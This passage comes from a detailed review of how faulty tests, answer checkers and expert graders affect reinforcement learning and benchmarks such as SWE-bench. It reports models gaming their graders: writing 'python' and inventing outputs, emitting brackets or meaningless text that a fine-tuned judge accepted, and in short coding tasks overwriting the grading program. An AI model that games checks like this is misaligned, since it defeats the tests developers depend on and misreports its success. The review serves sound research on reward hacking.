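Stroebl and colleagues measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which extend older sets with many more tests. They used the original tests to decide which programs passed and the extended tests to decide which were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. For some of these models, the ceiling was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model from OpenAI, so even unlimited attempts could not match it. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

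They also found that a pass became less trustworthy as the number of attempts rose. A model solves easy problems within a few attempts, so those still unsolved after many attempts are the hard ones, where purity is low. When they counted the harm of a wrong program as four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested in this part of the work. They note that a few problems with poor tests account for much of the gap between models, and that the experiments cover only coding. Their setup also has no false negatives.

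Iyengar found that f, the share of wrong programs that pass, rises with the ability of the model that wrote them, plausibly because a capable model's mistakes are subtler and show up only on unusual inputs. Purity still tends to improve as models get stronger, since p rises too, but by less than it would with a fixed f.

Resampling does not change the model, so the ceiling stays the same, but training feeds the passes back into the model. In the shortcut example, purity starts at 95% and falls to 17% by the time the shortcut accounts for half of all attempts. Stroebl and colleagues warn that developers face the same risk when they build training data by keeping only the outputs that pass a test, because the data then includes false passes labelled as correct.

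### When a proxy reward can't be hacked

Can a designer write a reward that is simpler than the true one but never misleads? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a mathematical answer. They compare policies, where a policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in each situation. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

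$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Here J₁ and J₂ are the policies' expected total rewards under the two functions, not Youden's index. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, and the two functions are called unhackable.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that some policy in the set can vary slightly in every direction without leaving it. On such a set, if two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies identically. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Every policy is therefore a point in a space of frequencies, and each reward function sets the direction in which expected reward increases. If two reward functions have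 different directions, some small step increases expected reward under one and decreases it under the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, it never scores one set of rooms above another that the owner prefers, so it is unhackable even though it ignores the kitchen. This holds only if the robot makes definite choices. If it can act at random, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time. The proxy scores this at 0.5 and always cleaning just the attic at 1, while the owner values them at 1.5 and 1. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its situation is closer to the second case.

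Limiting the set of policies can help, but the most obvious limits do not. Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies that score near the top on the reward, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still have volume. For a finite set of policies, they prove that every reward function has an informative, unhackable proxy that differs from it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of that proof by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, an informative proxy must rank them the same way as the true reward or the opposite way.

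The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. It also counts a proxy reward as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, however small the loss and however unlikely training is to reach those policies. Policies with a low proxy reward and a high true one count too, though training would seldom find them. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". The theorem compares two fixed functions, so it applies to a reward model as much as to a test, but not to an expert who changes the criteria after seeing what the model does.

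*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what a developer cares about. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and training on the proxy must leave the true reward below the base policy's. The flawed test in the shortcut example meets both conditions, since it agrees with the truth on about 99% of attempts at the start and training on it takes the share of right outputs from 20% towards zero. Under the judge who accepts 5% of wrong outputs at random, that share rises as the shortcut disappears.

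## Training experiments with known errors in the grader

To measure how a grading error affects training, researchers need a faulty grader to set the rewards and a reliable one to measure the model's true performance. Real tasks seldom have a reliable grader, but arithmetic does, so Egashira and colleagues trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They gave the answer checker a different fault in each run and tracked the model's true accuracy with an intact copy.

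### Faults planted in an arithmetic checker

The main runs used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which have 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers trained them with DAPO, a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization. Each run lasted 500 steps, and each step used 64 sums with four rollouts per sum, so one faulty checker graded 128,000 rollouts. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new sums, with 16 attempts at each.

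| Fault in the checker | Accuracy, Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy, OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Model before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No fault | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
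| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, random errors mostly delayed learning. The largest loss from random errors was 13.5 points, for OLMo, when the grader rejected half of the correct answers. The model may have needed more than 500 training steps to recover.

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models learned to avoid them. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused the language-identification program to misidentify the language. Both then learned the arithmetic, though later than with an accurate checker.

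The systematic false positives did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, it passed almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The advantages then carried little information, so learning stalled with the reward close to its maximum. When the checker rewarded "Certainly", the models learned to open with that word and then do the sum, mostly correctly, and accuracy again settled well below the clean run.

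With "python", accuracy collapsed. The models wrote what looked like a Python program and then made up a number as its output. Training had rewarded this way of answering, which doesn't solve sums, and the models lost their initial ability to solve them.

These patterns held when the researchers repeated the main runs with three random seeds (different random starting conditions) and when they trained a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for 250 steps.

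### Why the starting error rate did not predict the outcome

"Certainly" and "python" both earned an automatic pass, so the difference must lie in the outputs that contain them. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t, meaning the feature that sets off the false pass:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^{*}(y_i)$$

S_t is the set of outputs that contain the trigger, and A\* is the advantage each output would get from an intact checker. C(t) is positive if outputs with the trigger are better than average for their problem, and negative if they are worse. Suppose a phrase appears in two outputs from different groups, each with one right output out of four. If one of the two outputs is right and the other wrong, their advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, so C(t) is about +0.58.

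The researchers then made about 60 different three-token phrases into triggers, with one OLMo training run for each. Every phrase already appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's outputs. They give four examples in detail:

| Phrase that earns an automatic pass | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
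| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were almost equally common, so the checker's false-positive rate was similar at the start of both runs, but accuracy ended at 68% in the first run and 2% in the second. "To the result" comes up naturally when adding numbers. "Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model in that run learned to repeat those instructions and never answer.

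Among the less common phrases, the potentially harmful one, "let me verify", did no damage. The model stopped writing it as it learned to do the sums. According to the selection equation, even a rare phrase should spread if answers containing it always pass, but only slowly. Honest accuracy rose quickly in these runs, so the phrase probably didn't have time to spread.

Another experiment compared two versions of the near-miss fault, one where the checker accepted wrong answers on both sides of the true value and one where it accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker therefore made fewer errors at the start, but it trained worse models, especially with OLMo. The researchers suggest that it pushed the model steadily towards guessing too high or too low.

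A developer could estimate the conditional advantage before training if an expert supplied correct grades for a sample of the untrained model's outputs. But the developer would also need to know which feature triggers the false passes, and in practice this is usually unknown.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Researchers who plant faults in a grader can choose ones that are easy to exploit. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, instead studied faults already present in a widely used test suite, MBPP. The original MBPP has about three tests for each of its short Python exercises, and MBPP+, which Stroebl and colleagues also used, adds about a hundred more per exercise.

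Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct in two arms, each on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps with five random seeds. Only the reward differed, with programs having to pass the original tests in one arm and the extra tests in the other. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both arms on 292 held-out exercises. Before collecting the data, Zhang preregistered the main analysis, which means fixing it in writing, and set 1.5 percentage points as the loss that would count as harmful.

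The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training than the stronger tests. On the held-out exercises, the arm with the stronger tests scored only 0.20 points higher (90% interval −0.42 to +0.74). The extra reward therefore did not reflect extra ability, but training with the original tests did not reduce ability much.

However, accuracy on new exercises rose by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the arm and the benchmark. A bad grader can't lower accuracy by many points when training with a good one adds so few. But a loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit that Zhang reports, would still be about a third of the average gain.

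Zhang also inspected all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones, and judged 47.57% of them to be truly wrong (95% interval, 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed because of problems in the extra tests, such as inputs that the exercise does not allow. Under the first version of the inspection rules, the share judged wrong was 68.84%, and it fell as Zhang identified more such problems. Programs that failed only the extra tests made up about 15% of the rewarded programs, so roughly 7% of the rewards went to programs with real bugs.

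That 15% barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. It would have grown if the model had been learning to exploit the tests. On the exercise with the most persistent false passes, all 55 truly wrong programs were different from one another, so the model had not settled on a trick. Untrained models also produced the same wrong outputs on most of the exercises where false passes kept recurring. Zhang concludes that the weak tests failed to correct mistakes the model already made and did not cause new ones.

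Two other model families, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, gave similar results for the share of truly wrong programs (45% and 63%) and showed no growth in false passes. Zhang then trained both for 800 steps and again saw no growth. The Llama result is weak evidence because the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

Zhang, the sole author, discloses that language models wrote and ran the analysis code and drafted the text. Zhang ruled on individual programs. In several cases, a separate copy of a model recomputed the main figures from the raw data alone.

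### When training finds a gap

Training makes a model exploit a grading error more often when the model can find the exploit and the exploit earns more reward than honest work. Both conditions held for "python" in the arithmetic runs. The models already wrote the word often enough for training to reinforce it, and it passed on every sum, while honest attempts passed about 20% of the time at the start.

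The bugs in Zhang's experiment were different. A program that mishandles an empty list may pass three weak tests on one exercise, but writing such programs is not a method that carries over to the next. Buggy programs that passed also received the same reward as correct ones. About half of all rollouts passed the extra tests, so the model was already being rewarded fairly often for correct code. A program that passes the original tests is also probably closer to correct than one that fails them, so even a false pass may have taught the model something useful.

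Egashira and colleagues also did runs in which one condition was missing. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault had no effect. When an output containing "python" earned a false pass only half the time, the models did not exploit the fault, and training was only slightly slower than with an intact checker. At 80%, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. The Qwen model first moved towards collapse, then began to recover after about step 100.

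This pattern fits the selection equation, since honest attempts in these runs soon passed more than half the time.

Models also learn to exploit some grader errors much sooner than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in language models that graded against a rubric. Models trained with these graders learned to exploit six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Biases less related to the task took longer to exploit.

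### A more accurate grader that trained a worse model

Rule-based answer checkers are rigid, so an obvious improvement is to let a language model judge whether an answer matches the key. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this for mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first compared graders with GPT-4o's labels on a fixed set of 8,000 answers. Two people checked 1,000 labels, including some from a science collection, and agreed with nearly all of them.

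When the rule-based checkers accepted an answer from a strong model, they were right more than 99% of the time. But they accepted only 86% of right answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four collections. They also missed more right answers from stronger models, which solved harder problems and gave answers in more varied forms. On a collection of general science questions, one checker accepted only 47% of right answers.

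Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with three graders and compared average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 41.0 before this training and 55.0 after training with a rule-based checker alone. It scored 57.3 with a hybrid grader, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter language model rechecked the answers the rules had rejected, but training took 25.7% longer.

Fine-tuning the small language model made it a better grader on the fixed answers that the rules had not accepted. It recognised 62% of the right ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But it did worse when used in training. After about 450 steps, the reward shot up while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply, because the model being trained had begun to answer with a single bracket or a long run of meaningless text, which the grader accepted. The trained model's best score before the collapse was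 55.6, barely above the score with the rules alone.

A follow-up test with deliberately deceptive answers did not clearly explain why only the fine-tuned grader failed in training. The fine-tuned grader accepted answers that were little more than an empty symbol 29.5% of the time, but the original small model, which held up in training, also accepted them 23.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model being trained was not strong enough to find the original grader's weaknesses. If that is right, a grader that holds up in one training run may fail when used to train a more capable model.

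The grader xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, was more reliable. The deceptive answers that Huang and colleagues highlight fooled it at most about 1% of the time, and in training its grades stayed within 0.4 percentage points of GPT-4o's. The researchers think that written reasoning gives a deceptive answer more chances to influence the verdict. They trained with this grader only on mathematics, where it could compare each answer with a reference answer.

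Gupta and Joshi report that a grader's offline accuracy only roughly predicts training results. In one study, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In another, a grader far more accurate than a rule-based checker raised the final score by only 0.8 points.

### Better tests, answer keys and rubrics

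Other experiments repaired the specification and then trained on it. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for programming competitions, where a solution must be fast as well as correct. In the paper's example, a program must find the total distance from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A naive program adds up each path separately. This is fast enough on randomly generated trees, because the paths are short. On a tree that is one long chain of 100,000 points, the program needs about five billion additions and runs out of time. A test suite catches the naive program only if the person writing the tests thinks to include such a chain.

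He and colleagues had a language model describe flawed solutions and write programs that generate inputs meant to make them fail. They ran up to eight correct human-written solutions on each input to get the expected answers. The resulting tests cover 26,600 problems. The share of accepted programs that were correct was about 11 percentage points higher on average than with existing tests, and as much as 40 points higher on harder problems. They report that the better tests also produced better coding models, both in reinforcement learning and when they trained a model only on its passing answers.

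This seems to contradict Zhang, who found that better tests added little. But the older competition tests had far more room for improvement. He et al. found that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, an older collection, are wrong. A slow brute-force approach also works on many problems, so it could spread, unlike the scattered bugs in MBPP, although neither experiment tested this explanation.

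Gupta and Joshi describe a study of wrong answer keys, in which researchers replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. On average over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was. A mathematical correction for noisy grades did not help, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates. Only checking the answers again helped, which is a reason for experts with limited time to verify a key before training starts.

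Rubrics can also fail because they leave out some of what makes an answer good. In a study of medical questions that Gupta and Joshi review, a weak judge applied a rubric during training, and the share of newly credited points that the answers did not deserve rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge applied the rubric correctly, and there was no such rise. Yet judges who graded without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of the questions.

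### How far the evidence reaches

Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies and found that the outcome of training depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the errors. Errors that the model can't trigger, such as the false passes on MBPP, either do little harm or reduce accuracy gradually.

The evidence behind this pattern is narrow. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, the models rarely exceed 32 billion parameters, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Several important results come from a single random seed. The review compares the direction of effects but not their size, because the studies use different models and training budgets.

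Model families react differently to the same grader errors, so results from one family may not apply to others. In one study, when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another study, training on random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, not far below the 29.1 points from correct rewards. One proposed explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. If a model partly remembers a benchmark, its score is a poor measure of how much a faulty grader has hurt it. Egashira and colleagues avoided this problem by generating new sums, and Zhang by repeating the experiment with two other families.

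The review found no training study of grading errors on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, such as repairing a large piece of software. Tests for these tasks take the most expert time to write, and honest attempts at them fail most often. The closest evidence comes from short programming tasks in which models could overwrite the program that graded them. Models learned to do this most readily when they rarely succeeded honestly. Phi-4-mini ended up hacking the grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the tasks.

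## Audits of published test suites

Auditors have examined tests for software repair more closely than any others, and most of their work concerns SWE-bench, a standard set of tasks for measuring models, drawn from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts with an issue, which is a bug report or request filed with the project. The model gets the issue and the old code and writes a patch, a proposed change to the code. The patch succeeds if it passes the tests that the project's developers added with their own fix and breaks none of the older tests. The model never sees the tests. Skilled programmers wrote them to check one particular fix, but SWE-bench uses them to grade every other fix as well.

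### Three developers per problem

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes the first large check of these tests. OpenAI gave 1,699 randomly chosen problems to 93 developers who knew Python and had passed an onboarding test. Three developers rated each problem from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped any problem that received a 2 or 3.

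The developers flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. In one problem, the issue described a function that ignored one of its settings. The test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

Letting any one developer remove a problem inflates these figures. If each developer wrongly flagged 10% of sound problems, independently of the others, the rule would remove 27% of sound problems. OpenAI said the filter, which removed 68.3% of the problems overall, was probably overzealous. It released 500 of the remaining problems as SWE-bench Verified. The developers had rated the tests only for being too strict, and had just a free-text field for noting that a wrong patch could pass.

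OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. The audit found that the screening had missed serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imports a function by a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 26 more, the tests checked for functionality that the description did not mention. The other 7 had various faults.

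All three developers had approved each of these 82 problems in 2024. They had judged the tests by reading them, while the 2026 reviewers started with problems that a capable model kept failing.

A problem that a model solves can still have a faulty test. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not name, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Some of the 362 problems that o3 solved consistently may therefore have strict tests too.

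### Longer tasks with written requirements

Epoch AI points out that the screening favoured clearly written issues, and that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the fixes in under an hour. In February, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects, and many of the reference solutions change several files. People wrote out the requirements for each task to make the grading fair. The top score on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

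OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* in July 2026. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks the filter passed, so both counts leave out any broken tasks it missed.

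OpenAI sorted the faults into four kinds:

- tests that enforce details the prompt does not specify
- prompts that leave out requirements the tests enforce
- prompts that mislead the model or contradict the tests
- tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix can pass

Only the last kind of fault lets incorrect work pass. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%, the largest difference between the two reviews.

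In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) revised the same 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them (66%). That is about twice OpenAI's figure, mostly because they counted more kinds of change. In 223 of the 480 tasks, they changed only the grading files, for example a script that ran a project's entire test suite when only a few tests mattered. Excluding those leaves 257 tasks (35%), which is close to the engineers' count. Some of the 223 changes did fix real faults, since a script that runs out of memory fails correct patches. Among the 257 tasks, the most common fault was a test that required something the instructions never stated (141 tasks). Tests that checked too little accounted for 34.

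### Wrong answers that pass

A loose test is harder to notice because nobody complains about a pass. Researchers first measured the problem on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, and the largest drop in models' scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts each model had. Gupta and Joshi also report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

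The loose tests in SWE-bench have less effect on average scores. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches from three tools on the Verified set and found that removing the wrong ones lowered the tools' success rates by 4.5 percentage points on average. *RoboBugBench* (2026) cites a study in which the tests for 77% of the Verified problems accepted at least one wrong patch. These results are compatible. If 5% of passing patches are wrong and each problem has 30 independent passing patches, the tests for about 79% of problems will have accepted at least one wrong patch.

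*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method for adding tests to SWE-bench. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or about 20%. Before that count, the SWE-ABS researchers found that some of their new tests for 53 of the 500 problems depended on the particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. Adding tests to catch wrong solutions can therefore make a test suite too strict, as happened with some of MBPP's extra tests in Zhang's experiment.

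Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models search for patches that passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference patch, and counted these as wrong. R2E-Gym, in the table, is a collection of tasks for training models.

| Task set | Model that searched | Tasks that accept a wrong patch |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 49 (22.4%) |
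| SWE-bench Verified | Claude Sonnet 5.5, three runs | 28, 29 and 28 of 49 (57.8% on average) |
| R2E-Gym | Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 to 4 of 16 |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 23 of 100 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 9 of 112 |

The first version of the paper gave 28.6% for SWE-bench Verified, and other papers still cite roughly that figure, along with 25% for R2E-Gym. Rajan lowered the first figure after finding that the tests for three of the 14 tasks had accepted only the correct fix. A patch that differs from the reference can also be a valid alternative. Counting only differences on inputs that the issue describes lowers Sonnet 4's figure to 4 of 49 and Sonnet 5.5's to between 9 and 12. The 49 tasks come from two of the 12 projects.

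Rajan audited SWE-bench Pro V2 after its repair. Dan and colleagues' engineers had not written new tests, so they had discarded most of the tasks whose tests they judged too weak. Rajan's search still found wrong patches that passed the tests for nearly a quarter of the tasks sampled from those that remained.

### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

Formal statements in mathematics can be wrong in the same way as the program specifications that Bursuc and colleagues read. In Lean, a widely used proof language, a small program called the kernel verifies every proof. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on the statements in five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a machine could confirm 398 of them as faults. These numbers do not give an error rate, because they cover 13 overlapping versions of the benchmarks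 and half of the confirmed faults are of one type in one benchmark.

Some faults come from the Lean language itself. In its natural numbers, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a statement written with ordinary subtraction in mind can become a different theorem. Other statements are weaker than intended. An AI system called Aristotle proved a version of one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that was easier than he meant. Nobody had noticed the mistake in the formal statement until the system found a trivial proof.

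Errors in formal statements can make models' scores too low or too high. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two proof-writing models on 20 problems whose statements were impossible to prove, and neither model solved any. After they corrected the statements, one model solved 3 and the other solved 2. In another benchmark, ProofNet, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the models' scores.

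Careful experts make these mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 theorems from a leading journal. Its authors formalised and reviewed every statement by hand. Language models then audited the statements and found mistakes in 11, which the authors confirmed and fixed. In 7 more cases, the original Annals paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false.

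### How the choice of problems shapes the percentage

OpenAI's 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model often failed. If the other 362 problems in SWE-bench Verified had no faults, the share for the whole set would be 82 in 500, or 16%. The true share is higher. It is therefore unsafe to conclude from the 59% and the 30% that SWE-bench Pro has better tests, or from the 16% and the 30% that tests get worse as tasks get longer.

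In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in the same way as SWE-bench. Two language models looked for requirements in the tests that the issue did not state. A test counted as faulty only if it rejected an alternative fix that the models had written and considered reasonable. By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test.

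The researchers also had a model with 9 billion parameters attempt each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had such a test, against 20% of those it sometimes solved. An auditor who drew equally from the two groups would report 47%, and one who drew 15% of the tasks from the unsolved group would report 28%. Two of the authors checked 45 flagged requirements without knowing the models' verdicts, and both agreed with 33 of them. When the researchers added the missing requirement to the issue, the model passed those tasks an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts.

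An audit that begins with failed attempts will mostly find tests that are too strict, because tests that are too loose show up among the passes. Zhang and colleagues also examined passes. Of 1,854 different patches that passed, 26.1% were counted as wrong, and there was no consensus among the models that another 37.3% were right. When two of the authors checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, one agreed on 10 and the other on 12. False passes were common at every level of difficulty, but overly strict tests were not.

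### From a gap to a training failure

An audit can prove that a gap exists by producing a wrong answer that passes, but it cannot show that a model in training would find the gap, or would earn more reward by exploiting it than by solving the task correctly. For 8% of DeepSWE's tasks, Rajan's search found a wrong patch that passed. But of 1,344 passing patches that five leading models had submitted to DeepSWE's public leaderboard, the reviewing models judged only 12 (0.9%) wrong. Rajan also examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and were then used to train another model, and the reviewing model judged 6.9% of them wrong.

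Even false passes that enter training may do little damage, as in Zhang's MBPP experiment. Zhang and colleagues found the same on SWE-Gym, where training the 9-billion-parameter model with extra tests that caught a quarter of the false passes did not detectably change its scores on new tasks.

The strict tests that audits find most easily may also do the least harm in training. When every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing and only computing power is wasted. A faulty task that the model sometimes solves is worse, because training rewards only the correct patches that happen to match an unstated detail. In Zhang and colleagues' training runs, such tasks supplied about a fifth of the groups from which the model could learn.

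Audits can also understate the danger, because they test a fixed set of outputs while a model in training keeps changing. Rajan found gaps in more than twice as many SWE-bench Verified tasks after replacing Sonnet 4 with Sonnet 5.5, although the tests were the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model grader that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. They know of no study that has measured, during reinforcement learning, how much audits of fixed outputs understate the errors a model can exploit.

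## How reliable expert judgment of single answers is

A test suite scores the same output the same way every time, except when a test is unstable. Experts may disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. AI companies still pay for expert judgment. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that these companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance professionals to write tasks, solutions and reward criteria and, in some cases, to grade model outputs. The value of that grading depends on how long a review takes, how often it is right, and whether a model can learn during training to fool the reviewer.

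### Reviewing a day's work

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark relies on expert judges because its tasks are hard to grade automatically. Professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote the tasks from their own work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, *GDPval*, 2025). For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other professionals in the same occupation received the request and ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, such as spreadsheets or slide decks, to compare models' work with a professional's.

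A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks, which would cost $361 at the median wage for the occupation. Reviewing a model's deliverable took 109 minutes and cost $86. The actual cost is probably higher, because experts this senior earn more than the median. The review times come from each grader's first review of a task, so later reviews of the same task may go faster.

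At 109 minutes per review, a test that takes a 40-hour week to write saves time once there are more than about 22 samples to judge. Judging all 320 rollouts from the earlier example would take about 580 hours, or more than 14 working weeks, and cost about $27,500. This comparison assumes someone could write an adequate test for a legal memo or a marketing plan in a week, which is doubtful.

Two experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human as 0, so two graders half agree when one calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time, but chance agreement is higher when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o's deliverables won only 12.5% of their comparisons, and two graders who each favoured the model at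 random that often would agree 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, but this is little evidence that experts judged their work carefully.

OpenAI also asked more experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to the human version. In about 23% of these ratings, the new expert preferred the model's version. Some of the disagreement may come from style. The researchers removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. A grader who preferred one of these styles would make systematic errors.

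An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably. The researchers do not consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Physicians with the same rubric

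Judges in HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark, make much smaller decisions. A physician reads a medical conversation, a model's response and one written criterion, and decides whether the response meets the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, most judged by exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them.

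Little of this disagreement comes from some physicians grading more strictly than others. The identity of the physician explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. About 82% of the variation was specific to the combination of response, criterion and physician. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, against 13.2% when it contained no uncertainty. They split on 13.4% when the medical question itself had no settled answer, about the same as with no uncertainty. So a developer can reduce disagreement somewhat by giving physicians a complete case, though these types of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation.

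GPT-4.1 agrees with the physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured agreement on 3,000 of the graded examples using macro-F1, which weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and equals 1 when two graders always agree. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against each other.

Newer medical studies find similar levels of agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. A common way to allow for luck is Cohen's kappa,

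$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

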